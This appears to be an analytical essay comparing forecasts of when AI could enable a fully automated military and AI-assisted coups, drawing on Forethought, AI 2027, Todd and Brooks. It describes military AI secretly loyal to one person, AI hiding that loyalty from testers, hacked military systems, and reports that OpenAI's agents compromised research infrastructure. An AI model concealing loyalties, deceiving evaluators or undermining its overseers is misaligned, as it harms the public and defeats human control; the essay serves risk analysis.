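
The table compares the works, starting with the Forethought report. The last column shows whether each work's argument depends on a fully automated military.

| Work | What is dated | Date | Hedge | Is full automation required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought report | Expert-surpassing AI | Within 5 or 10 years of April 2025 | "Plausibly", amid "broad disagreement" | No, though the risk is greatest with very wide deployment |
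| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Parity between AI and human research effort, followed by a decade of compressed progress | Parity within two decades of 2025 | "Likely"; a lag of a few years may follow | Nearly, for a ruler who wants no supporters; not for a coup |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Nothing of their own | None | They quote Critch's 2030 to 2040 without adopting it | No, because the check weakens by degrees |
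| Stix and colleagues | AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence | By 2030 | "Could", on the word of companies and experts | No, but deep use of AI in the military adds to the danger |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | A chain of events, including the automation of AI research | Early 2027 for AI close to the best research engineers | Roughly the authors' mode; their median for AGI is later | No, since the scenario is a forecast of events and not an argument from one premise |

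The four works that argue for a risk all claim that power could become dangerously concentrated if machines take over certain kinds of work and nobody builds safeguards. The truth of that claim doesn't depend on whether this happens in 2030 or 2060. The works need a date only to persuade people to start preparing now, and the earliest plausible date for any of the dangerous abilities is enough for that. Estimating when robots could replace infantry would take a great deal of effort and hardly change the advice, and critics could easily attack the estimate.

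A scenario has to include a date for the automated army, because what people in the story do next depends on whether the army exists before or after a rival state's and on who is in office at the time. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), reflects the difference between scenarios and discussions of risk by covering autonomous weapons and power concentration as risks in the main text and putting *AI 2027* in an appendix on forecasting scenarios.

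Lifland said in his AXRP interview that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work things out in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even if any particular one is unlikely. People can also find out fairly soon whether a specific date was wrong. By October 2026, the early-2026 date in *AI 2027* had passed and the June 2027 date was eight months away. The Forethought report's "5 or 10 years" can't be shown to be wrong until 2035.

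It might be even harder to tell whether MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade had begun. Stix and colleagues point out that a software intelligence explosion inside a company would not require the new data centres that normally alert outsiders, so the research that eventually makes a robot army possible could be well under way before anyone outside the company knew. The army itself would be harder to hide because somebody would have to build the factories.

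## The view that automated forces would follow quickly once AI automates research

Although the Forethought report gives no date for a fully automated military, it contains most of an argument that one could exist within a few years of the automation of AI research. Other writers, including MacAskill and Todd, supply the rest. The argument has five stages, and some have much better support than others:

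1. AI systems take over the work of the researchers who improve AI. This is an assumption, though AI companies now publish evidence that bears on it.
2. AI then improves much faster than before. Davidson has estimated the probability of this.
3. A company or a government sets a very large number of AI researchers to work on weapons and robots. The number is an estimate. The claim that they would work on weapons is an argument from competition between states.
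4. Designs that would have taken human engineers decades arrive in months or years. This is an argument, and no one has made an estimate for weapons in particular.
5. AI-run factories build the machines in large numbers. There are rough estimates of cost and speed, but they assume that somebody has already designed a robot good enough to replace a person.

### How much of AI research AI now does

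The delay starts when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. According to AI companies, this had not happened by September 2026, though AI was already doing much of that work.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents, systems that work through tasks step by step on their own, for every day of human work. Before June, agents had done fewer days of work than humans. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

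An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

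Anthropic published a different measure later that month. It said its AI model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from 1 percent in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used, which comes from Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, the "leads" level, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, works out a solution, tests it and puts it into use with no human involvement. In August, more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research was at level 3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at level 5.

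The rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months may not continue at the same pace to 100 percent in 2027, because the tasks that AI takes over last are likely to be the ones it finds hardest. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Something similar had already happened at Anthropic by June, when Claude was writing so much code that human review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

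Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much a whole process gains when part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI does half of the work 100 times as fast, the whole process goes only about twice as fast. If it does 90 percent of the work at that speed, the process goes about nine times as fast, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

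If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no time, and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work. It could be smaller, because people have to supervise what Claude leads, and because those tasks may originally have taken less than 26 percent of the time.

OpenAI's target for 2028 is also less than full automation. The company wants to build an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision". Even if it succeeds in March 2028, the delay might not have begun, because Davidson's estimate of the jump in AI capabilities starts from the full automation of AI research. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself.

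Safety problems have already interrupted AI research. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on Astra, its most advanced class of model, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The affected research teams used a further 59 percent less computing power on that class within a week, but increased use on other models offset about 85 percent of the fall. A restriction on one model may therefore slow a company's research less than it appears to. A general pause would slow it more, and if it came after AI had automated research, it would directly lengthen the delay before automated forces.

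Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, notes that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. On one benchmark, AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and they saturated it fifteen months later. This shows that they can do an important part of a researcher's job, but not how much sooner the next model will be ready. The best evidence therefore comes from companies measuring themselves, with methods that OpenAI calls preliminary.

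### How large the jump would be

Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that AI would make three years' progress in four months, which is nine times the recent rate. The Forethought report compares three years of progress to the difference between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and ChatGPT. The estimate includes only progress from better software. If the company also bought more chips, designed better ones or gave more of them to research, progress would be faster still.

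Amdahl's law rules out a ninefold speedup if more than a ninth of the original work still goes at its old pace. Full automation removes human delays by definition, so the most likely remaining bottleneck is computing power. Researchers have to train and test AI models to find out whether an idea works, and adding AI researchers doesn't add the chips this requires. OpenAI already calls computing power a "gating factor" and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. But very good researchers might get more out of each experiment. Davidson gives a 40 percent chance of at least three years' worth of progress in those four months, so even on his own estimate a jump that large is somewhat less likely than not.

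The 40 percent in the Forethought report came from a paper that Davidson had not yet published. Forethought's later work on the question, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. One input is how far AI software could improve before reaching its limits. To choose its range, the author asked various people how AI could become more efficient than the human brain, and by how much, then had others review the results.

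The author called these estimates "especially speculative" in a comment and agreed it was fair to say that the range should be much wider, with more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions". Finnveden, Davidson's co-author on the Forethought report, had made a similar point.

A wider range for the limits of software matters more for what happens after the first four months. It doesn't change the figure for those months, because the limits determine how long rapid progress can last, and an AI system could make three years' progress without coming near them. If the limits are very distant, AI might become so much better than human engineers that it could solve robotics problems with far fewer experiments. If they are close, rapid progress could end with AI only somewhat better than the best engineers, and an automated army would have to wait for more ordinary research.

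### How many researchers there would be

The estimate that an AI company could run between one million and ten billion human-equivalent copies by 2030 begins with a forecast of its chips. Epoch AI expects the largest company to have the equivalent of about 100 million H100s, a leading AI chip when it made the forecast. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Epoch assumes that the company would get 40 percent of that in practice:

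10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ operations per second

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar get the range of copies by dividing this by high and low estimates for the human brain. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, about five times the roughly 1,800 hours an average American worker does. They therefore estimate that the copies would be equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion human workers.

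About 20 million people, counted as full-time equivalents, work in research and development worldwide. One company would therefore have between a quarter as many researchers as the world has now, at the bottom of the range, and 2,500 times as many, at the top. The Forethought report says that AI systems could direct more labour to military research, cyber offence and strategic planning than the entire world does today, "by orders of magnitude". Only a fraction of the world's researchers work in those fields, so this could be true across most of the range, but at the bottom it would depend on how small that fraction is.

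The report goes further on speed, claiming that AI from one project could put much more thought into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. At the bottom of the range, 5 million workers would do 2.5 million worker-years of research in six months, as much as 250,000 people do in ten years. The claim would then hold only if the project put every copy on the task and fewer than 250,000 people elsewhere worked on military research. At the top of the range, the claim would hold by a wide margin even if the project used only a hundredth of its copies.

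*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for technological growth, with an exponent of 0.75 on research effort, whose results vary widely across this range. If AI added the equivalent of 5 million workers to the existing 20 million, technology would at first advance about 18 percent faster. If it added 50 billion, the initial pace would be roughly 350 times as fast, until new discoveries became harder to make. The argument for a short delay needs far less than a 350-fold speedup, but an 18 percent speedup would hardly be an explosion.

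Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a figure at or above the top of the range is more plausible, partly because recent progress in AI suggests to them that the higher estimates of how many operations the brain uses are too high. They also expect companies to make AI more efficient than the brain, for example by training it on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime and by sending easy requests to smaller models. These reasons are sensible, but they are not measurements.

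The skill of AI researchers could matter as much as their number. The report cites research in which workers three standard deviations above the median were 25 times as productive as the median worker. If each AI researcher were worth ten human ones, even the bottom of the range would add the equivalent of 50 million human researchers, and by the same formula technology would advance about two and a half times as fast. The number of AI researchers would also soon rise above the bottom of the range. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year and that total AI thinking is growing more than 500 times faster than human thinking.

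No calculation shows how many of these researchers would work on weapons. Companies would also want them to improve AI, and customers would pay to use them for other work. The Forethought report relies on rivalry between states, arguing that if one country's AI were improving its weapons quickly, its rivals would fear falling behind and use their own AI the same way. If the top of the range is right, a small share of the researchers would be enough.

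### What it would cost to build the robots

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates what it would cost to run humanoid robots and how many the world could make. His inputs add up to roughly the $18 an hour that the Forethought report cites:

- A robot costs about $100,000 and works around the clock for three years, which is about $3.80 an hour.
- Maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year, which adds another $3.80.
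- Running the AI costs up to $10 an hour, at the prices OpenAI charged for its most expensive model when he wrote.
- Electricity costs about 3 cents an hour.

The cost falls below $1 an hour as both the robot and its AI get cheaper. If production rose a thousandfold, and costs fell as they have for solar panels, a robot would cost about $10,000, or about 80 cents an hour with maintenance. AI software becomes about three times as efficient every year, so the AI would cost almost nothing after six years. Todd thinks a robot might eventually cost $2,000, because it needs only about a tenth of the material in a car, and might run for less than 20 cents an hour.

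More than half of the $18 is the cost of running the AI, so a software intelligence explosion would remove most of it quickly. The rest would fall only as manufacturers built more robots.

Todd's estimates of speed matter more than his estimates of cost for the delay between automated research and automated forces. During the Second World War, car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft within a few years, and he suggests that they could switch to robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1,500 kilograms. If factories could turn half of that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they could make close to a billion a year, perhaps in under five years. Without the car factories, robot production would have to grow from about 10,000 a year. Tesla's car production more than doubled in many individual years. If robot production doubled every year, it would take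 17 years to reach a billion a year.

But an army doesn't need a billion robots. By the same arithmetic, a million would take the capacity that now makes about 107,000 cars, or roughly a thousandth of the world's output. If production doubled every year, it would take about seven years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a million. Todd guesses that with the help of superintelligence, production could grow between two and ten times as fast as it has historically, which would cut the seven years to between eight months and three and a half years. These numbers support a short delay better than anything in the Forethought report. However, they leave out the vehicles, aircraft and ammunition that the robots would need, and a shortage of one part, possibly the sensors Todd mentions, could delay everything.

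Todd says all this assumes robots that "can truly substitute for human jobs", and he thinks today's robots are far from able to do so. He also warns that production could take much longer to grow than he suggests.

### From software to industry

An intelligence explosion would have to extend beyond computers to produce an army. Forethought's researchers call the stage they think would come next an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots begin to expand physical production, including the production of more robots. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then machines build more machines without human help. Finally, manufacturers build things with atomic precision.

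They think the case that progress would feed on itself is stronger for physical industry than for software, although people who talk about AI improving itself usually have software in mind. Each improvement in software may be harder to find than the last, and eventually there may be none left. But factories that can build copies of themselves can double in number without any new ideas, given enough energy, materials and time.

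How long it would take to manufacture a large robot army is very uncertain. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week, as well as the limits that natural resources would impose. At one doubling a year, a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven years, which would put several years between a country's first good combat robots and a large army of them. The same increase takes less than seven weeks at one doubling a week, so manufacturing time would hardly matter.

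Binder's figure applies to an economy that is already fully automated, which would itself take time to achieve. A robot army might not have to wait for that. If building a million robots takes only a thousandth of the car industry's capacity, it might be enough for AI to tell human workers how to convert a few factories. The industrial explosion may therefore support the case for a short delay mainly through its first phase, which can start without capable robots.

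Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in the industrial explosion and might win it even after losing the race to AGI. If so, the country that first automates AI research may not be the first to have an automated army.

### What researchers cannot supply

The weakest part of the argument is the step from a very large amount of research to working designs. Research effort doesn't by itself supply tests, materials or factories. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new weapon normally takes 15 years, with nine spent on desk work and six on building prototypes, testing them and setting up production. If AI did the desk work in an afternoon, the weapon would still take six years. Adding more AI researchers would help only if they could find a way to shorten those six years.

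MacAskill and Moorhouse use a thought experiment in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test comes around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, rather than more than six years. Extra physicists might have saved some of that time, but workers also had to build enormous plants to produce the uranium and plutonium, and run them until there was enough for a bomb. To finish in 200 days, they would have had to build the plants and produce the material ten times as fast too.

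MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven. It would speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Military robots are somewhere in between. A developer can train a robot to walk over thousands of simulated years, but learning how a winter of mud wears down its joints requires testing a physical robot or already understanding that wear well enough to simulate it.

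Advocates of a short delay reply that the AI researchers would also work on the slow parts. The AIs could design better simulations, choose the most informative tests, run many of them at once and plan the factories during testing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect AI to automate physical labour as well as research, so machines could eventually do the building and testing too. MacAskill and Moorhouse already allow for some of the problem by requiring far more research effort than their formula says is necessary for a century of progress in a decade.

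These replies make a short delay possible, but they don't estimate how long it would take to turn better AI into a robot that can do an infantryman's job, and to test it. The delay could be two or three years if that work took a few months, but if it took ten years, fast software and fast factories would matter much less. Anyone who expects a short delay is assuming that AI researchers will be good enough to skip most of the slow experiments that human engineers have always needed.

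The reply that AI could start by directing human workers also weakens the wider argument about coups. Having people build the first robots would shorten the delay, but whoever wanted the army would need those people's cooperation until robots could build and repair other robots. However, factory workers have much less power to stop a coup than soldiers do, and they may not know what the machines are for.

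## The view that a coup needs much less than full automation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think automating a small part of the military could be enough for a coup, because coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" while other troops stood aside. If they are right, a long delay between automated AI research and a fully automated military would offer little protection. The danger could start years before full automation, even if full automation arrives exactly when forecast.

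A footnote in the Forethought report cites the political scientist Erica De Bruin for three examples of coups by small groups. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew the president, 60 did the same in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The three coups turned out very differently.

### Three coups by small forces

The Gabonese coup happened in February 1964, not in 1963, the year given in the footnote. On the night of 17 February, about 150 soldiers, gendarmes and policemen arrested President Léon M'ba and, soon afterwards, most of his ministers. Nobody fired a shot. Senior officers stayed at home and the public hardly reacted. The plotters made M'ba's main rival, Jean-Hilaire Aubame, head of a provisional government, although he had probably played no part in the plot.

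That government lasted two days. France had a treaty with Gabon, and Charles de Gaulle sent paratroopers, who toppled the new government on the night of 19 February and put M'ba back in office. He was still president when he died in 1967.

150 men did overthrow M'ba, but it is odd to call this a success. The case supports the claim that other forces in the same country may stand aside, which Singh attributes to their fear of joining the losing side. The French paratroopers didn't have that fear, because they had orders from Paris and their careers didn't depend on which Gabonese officers won. A small force that wins because everyone else hesitates is vulnerable to anyone who has no reason to hesitate.

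The American ambassador to Gabon thought the plotters might have been imitating Christophe Soglo, an officer who had seized power in Dahomey four months earlier. France disliked that coup too, but let it stand. Soglo took power again in 1965, and 60 soldiers removed him as president in December 1967.

Their leader, Maurice Kouandété, lost the presidency within four days and became prime minister under a provisional president, Alphonse Alley, whom Soglo had made chief of staff. Both had left office by July 1968, when Émile Derlin Zinsou became president. Kouandété overthrew Zinsou in December 1969 but was president for only three days. Removing a president didn't take many men, but Kouandété needed the rest of the army's agreement to stay in office.

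Ghana is the best of the three examples. Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings overthrew President Hilla Limann on 31 December 1981 and led the country until January 2001, first as head of a ruling council and from 1993 as president. But Rawlings had already led the country for almost four months in 1979, and Limann's government was struggling with foreign debt and very high inflation. His side in 1981 was a dissenting faction of the armed forces, so the coup probably began with ten soldiers but needed the support of more. Keeping power took still more people. In November 1982 the authorities arrested a sergeant on the ruling council after an apparent coup attempt, and other soldiers tried again in June 1983.

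The armies of Gabon and Dahomey were also tiny. Gabon's had about 600 men, roughly one battalion, so the coup there could not have involved "a few battalions". The 150 plotters were equivalent to a quarter of the army. Dahomey's army had about 800 men in 1963, and 60 soldiers would have been 7.5 percent of that. In a country with hundreds of thousands of troops at scattered bases, 60 soldiers might still reach the president, but the coup would then depend on many more commanders deciding to do nothing.

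Three successes are also weak evidence of how often small forces win. The Forethought report counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and these three are in the footnote because the forces were so small. Other factions have tried and failed. Loyal troops defeated part of Mauritania's army in March 1981 after heavy fighting, and a group of Gabonese soldiers tried to take power in January 2019 and failed the same day. When paratroopers rebelled in the Republic of the Congo in 1966, more than 200 Cuban soldiers who happened to be stationed in the capital protected the government. Estimating the odds would require counting all the small forces that tried.

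It is hard to know what this implies for a large, mature democracy. Such a country has far more soldiers who could intervene, and they expect one another to obey the law, so a small force should find it harder to win. On the other hand, if a coup succeeded in the United States or China, no foreign army would be strong enough to reverse it within two days, as France did for M'ba.

### Would soldiers stand aside for machines?

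In all three cases, soldiers stood aside for other human soldiers. In a partly automated military, soldiers would have to stand aside for machines, and there are reasons to think they would be less willing to.

When human troops surround a presidential palace, officers who hear about it learn that some of their colleagues have agreed to take part in the coup, which is evidence about what the rest of the army will do. If robots surround the palace, officers learn only that somebody controls the robots. The plotters may have no human support at all, so officers have less reason to expect their colleagues to side with the plotters.

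The Forethought report gives fear of bloodshed as one reason troops don't intervene. Officers may be unwilling to order an attack on their own countrymen, but few would mind destroying robots. But their own soldiers and nearby civilians could still die in the fighting.

A few hundred robots that reliably obeyed one person would also have an advantage over a force of sixty men, because any of the men could lose his nerve or warn the government beforehand.

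Davidson discussed a different kind of small force on AXRP. He suggested that 10 percent of military AI systems would be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is worrying because designing weapons to do nothing when the law is unclear sounds cautious. Systems designed this way would stand aside every time, while human soldiers might do so only if they were frightened or confused.

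Davidson's example lowers the share of machines that must be loyal, but it doesn't show that a coup could succeed when only 10 percent of an army is automated. The 90 percent that stay passive in his example are also machines. Human soldiers in their place might also do nothing, or they might retake the capital, so the example leaves open how much of the army must be automated.

### What must exist before each route is possible

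The Forethought report describes four routes to a coup that use military AI, and also discusses how AI could contribute to familiar kinds of coups and backsliding. The table lists what must exist first in each case.

| Route | What must exist first | Must the state's military already use autonomous systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Autonomous military systems in wide use, designed to obey one person even against the law | Yes |
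| Secret loyalty | Autonomous military systems in wide use, and AI that can hide a loyalty from the people who test it | Yes |
| Hacking | Autonomous military systems in wide use, and a few people with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else | Yes |
| Secret build-out of a new force | AI that can design weapons and run their manufacture, with access limited to a few people | No |
| Conventional military coup | Officers and troops willing to take part, and either exclusive access to advanced AI or an army that relies on AI advice | No |
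| Backsliding that ends in an executive coup | A head of state who wants more power, and AI that can do government work, surveillance or political strategy | No |

None of the routes requires an army to have replaced all of its soldiers. The first three require it to have replaced many, so slow procurement and cautious generals would delay them. Each also has a second condition, which a fully automated military would not necessarily meet.

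The second condition for secret loyalties may take time to meet. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Davidson said this route "more or less" requires AI to do most AI research. The route also depends on how many companies supply the army. On AXRP he said he knew of no case in which an arms manufacturer had used its own weapons to stage a coup. His explanations were that the manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, but the second would remain unless one company's AI designed most of the army's systems.

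The build-out route could be open before any army fields a robot soldier, so a government would not protect itself from it by refusing to automate its forces. However, the route needs some of the most advanced technology in the table. On AXRP, Davidson said that whether anyone could do it without first getting loyal AI into the state's institutions depends on how far one accepts "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence. The AI would have to achieve a great deal with relatively little physical infrastructure. If even superintelligent AI needed years of testing to make a good combat robot, this route would also open late.

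A conventional military coup still needs human troops, so their ability to refuse remains a check. But AI could weaken that check without replacing anyone. If officers decide what to do by guessing what other officers will do, whoever controls the information they rely on can influence those guesses. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned about an army in which most officers take strategic advice from the same AI system. They also expect AI to raise the background risk of coups by increasing political instability, for example through job losses and sharper rivalry between states.

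### Limited machines and a president's backing

In the July 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson thought it "not out of the question" that fairly limited military robots could be enough for a coup. But he asked why the existing military wouldn't simply take back control from such limited machines after a while. He concluded that the coup would probably need another source of legitimacy, such as a sitting president who supported it and pressed the military not to intervene.

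The historical cases fit this quite well. M'ba had a stronger claim to office than the men who arrested him, at least in the view of the French government, which sent the paratroopers. Rawlings had led Ghana before and was replacing an administration in economic trouble. In a more recent case, mentioned briefly in the AXRP conversation, the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in June 2023. His force answered to him and not to the regular army, much as a private robot army would answer to its owner, but he gave up within about a day.

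A president's backing matters so much because it changes what the remaining soldiers have to do. Suppose a president wants to clear protesters from the capital after losing an election. Without robots, he must order soldiers to use force, and many of them may refuse. But if he has a few thousand robots to clear the protesters, he can order the soldiers to stay in their barracks. An officer who would never fire on protesters might well obey that order, particularly if he isn't sure it is illegal. Partial automation could therefore remove much of soldiers' power to check a president while most of the army is still human.

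Someone without legal authority would need many more machines, because the army would have no reason to stay in its barracks. A company executive who relied on robots he had built might have to defeat the army outright. Automation could therefore become dangerous much earlier in the hands of a president than in those of an executive. How much earlier can't be worked out from a forecast of robotics, because it depends on how many soldiers would obey an order to do nothing, and so on the country's officers and politics.

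Davidson doubts that a president would need to use much force. He said on AXRP that a president with loyal machines would probably ignore the limits on his power a little more each time, and it would gradually become clear that nobody could stop him. The start of the danger would be hard to date even in retrospect, because the robots might never do anything dramatic.

Backsliding can start with much less than full automation. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Davidson says that a government could probably do a lot of surveillance and online content moderation with the AI systems of mid-2025. The Forethought report points out that governments often have legal powers they don't use fully because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them watch more people, or enforce the law selectively against opponents. So AI could already make backsliding worse in July 2025, and it has improved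 a good deal since.

Davidson did not think those systems could give one person complete control of a country. A ruler who uses AI to read everyone's messages still needs people to make arrests and guard prisons. He would be more powerful than before, but his police could still stop obeying him.

### Seizing power and keeping it

When AI could make a coup possible therefore depends on what the coup has to achieve. A coup that only has to remove a government needs no automation in some countries, as Kouandété showed twice. In a mature democracy, where soldiers would normally refuse to take part, a partly automated force backed by a president might be enough.

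Keeping power is harder than seizing it. Robots could protect a new ruler from crowds and some rival officers, but strikes could still bring the country to a halt, and the remaining human soldiers could turn against him. As automation spread, he would need the support of fewer workers and soldiers, so lasting rule may become possible gradually rather than in a single year.

A coup leader who wanted to rule without any human support would need full automation of the military and of most civilian work. Even if a few battalions are enough for a coup, that doesn't mean this level of automation will arrive any sooner. Rule without human support would also be the hardest outcome to undo. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that rulers in this position could stay in power indefinitely, although other countries might be able to prevent this if the rulers controlled only one state.

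These outcomes could happen in sequence in the same country. The Forethought report describes a leader who takes power with the help of human supporters and later replaces them all with AI, including his closest allies. In that case, the fully automated military would come after the coup, as one of its results.

The dictator's allies might see this coming. Each new shipment of robots would weaken the threat of rebellion that, on Boix and Svolik's account, makes a dictator share power. The allies would therefore have a reason to block the shipments or remove him early, and he would have a reason to hurry. They would have many chances to act if full automation were ten years away when he took power, but perhaps only one or two if it were eighteen months away. A forecast of when militaries will be fully automated would thus help show how long people could still remove a dictator after a coup,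 though it can't show when a coup becomes possible.

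## The view that robots and military caution would delay full automation

Some people expect a long delay between the automation of AI research and a fully automated military. They think that even if AI researchers design weapons quickly, it will take many years to build machines that can do a soldier's manual work, to get an army to agree to use them, or both.

The two delays can overlap, because an army can write rules and set up commands while engineers are still working on the robots. If, hypothetically, good enough robots arrive in 2040 and the generals are ready for them by 2035, caution adds no further delay.

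### Why hands are hard

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has built humanoid robots since the early 1990s. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he discussed companies such as Figure and Tesla, which expect their humanoids to replace people in manual jobs and do the work equally well for less money. He thinks expecting this "any time within decades" is "pure fantasy thinking". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the same view in *Fortune* the following February.

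Researchers have been trying for over 65 years to make robots handle objects. A computer-controlled arm was stacking blocks by 1961. The most common robot hand today is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks, nobody has made one that is strong and durable enough for industrial work. Such hands are unlikely to last longer in combat than in a factory.

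The methods for training robots' software also fail to capture touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the method that currently works best. A person steers a robot through an action lasting 10 to 30 seconds, repeats it hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to copy the recordings. One skill needs little data, since 300 recordings of a 20-second action total 100 minutes. But the person steering feels no force at the robot's wrists, can do little more with its fingers than open and close them, and has no sense of touch. Holson guesses that the resulting robots are precise to between one and three centimetres. That is enough for folding a towel, but a soldier also has to plug in a radio and tighten a tourniquet. Figure and Tesla have moved towards training on videos of people at work, which contain no touch data.

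The same kind of learning has already beaten expectations in speech recognition, image labelling and language, and Brooks admits that these advances surprised him too. But he argues that engineers had done preparatory work in each case. Telephone companies, for example, had worked out long before which parts of a sound signal a listener needs, and speech systems learn from signals processed with that knowledge. Makers of humanoid robots, by contrast, are trying to teach them dexterity without even recording most of what a human hand feels.

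Brooks differs most here from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who treat the control of robots as a software problem that rapid AI progress would solve. If Brooks is right, someone must first build a durable robot hand with many sensors and then collect data by handling real objects. A million AI researchers would start with neither the hand nor the data, though they might get both much sooner than people would. Sixty-five years of slow progress is good evidence about what human researchers will manage in the next ten years, but weaker evidence about a far larger and more skilled workforce.

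His argument is also about robots that replace people one for one. He expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's models nor human beings. (His own company sells warehouse robots on wheels, so he has a commercial interest in this view, as Figure and Tesla have in the opposite one.) An army could likewise build machines around its tasks instead of copying the human soldier. But its trucks, weapons and buildings are all designed for people with hands, so it would also have to replace much of that equipment.

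### What humanoid robots were doing in 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide from one research firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from a Chinese alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites the head of another Chinese industry body, who put the country's shipments above 40,000. The two highest figures come from bodies that represent the industry.

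Even the lower counts show fast growth. Counterpoint's figure for the half-year was almost four times that of a year earlier. By the end of September its total for 2026 had passed 38,000, with over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, compared with the 10,000 or so a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed in early 2025. If output then doubled every year, it would pass a million a year in 2031. The number of robots is therefore one of the weaker reasons to expect a long delay.

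The robots' current uses are a much better reason to expect a delay. Most of the third quarter's growth came from parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year. Unitree, the second largest, sells mainly to researchers, educators and developers. Counterpoint says factory and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. It doesn't include armed forces among the buyers it describes.

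AgiBot has robots loading machines and doing assembly work with manufacturers, and some robots in Chinese pharmacies have moved from a trial to daily operation. If these robots keep working without much help, Brooks will look too pessimistic. But a pharmacy, unlike most battlefields, is dry, flat and well lit, and its owner can call a technician. According to IT之家, even ordinary retail work exposes reliability problems that laboratory tests miss.

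AgiBot told Global Times that building a working prototype and maintaining robots over the long term are entirely separate challenges (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Maintaining a robot army would be expensive. If military robots lasted three years, as Todd assumed civilian ones would, a force of a million would need about 333,000 replacements a year in peacetime and many more in a war. The peacetime figure alone is roughly six times the likely output for 2026.

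Robots also have to stop to recharge. If a robot needed an hour of charging for every two hours of work (invented numbers), it would take three robots to keep two posts filled. Robots at a barracks could charge from the mains, but in the field someone would have to bring generators, fuel, spare parts and mechanics. The army would not be fully automated until machines also handled supply and repair.

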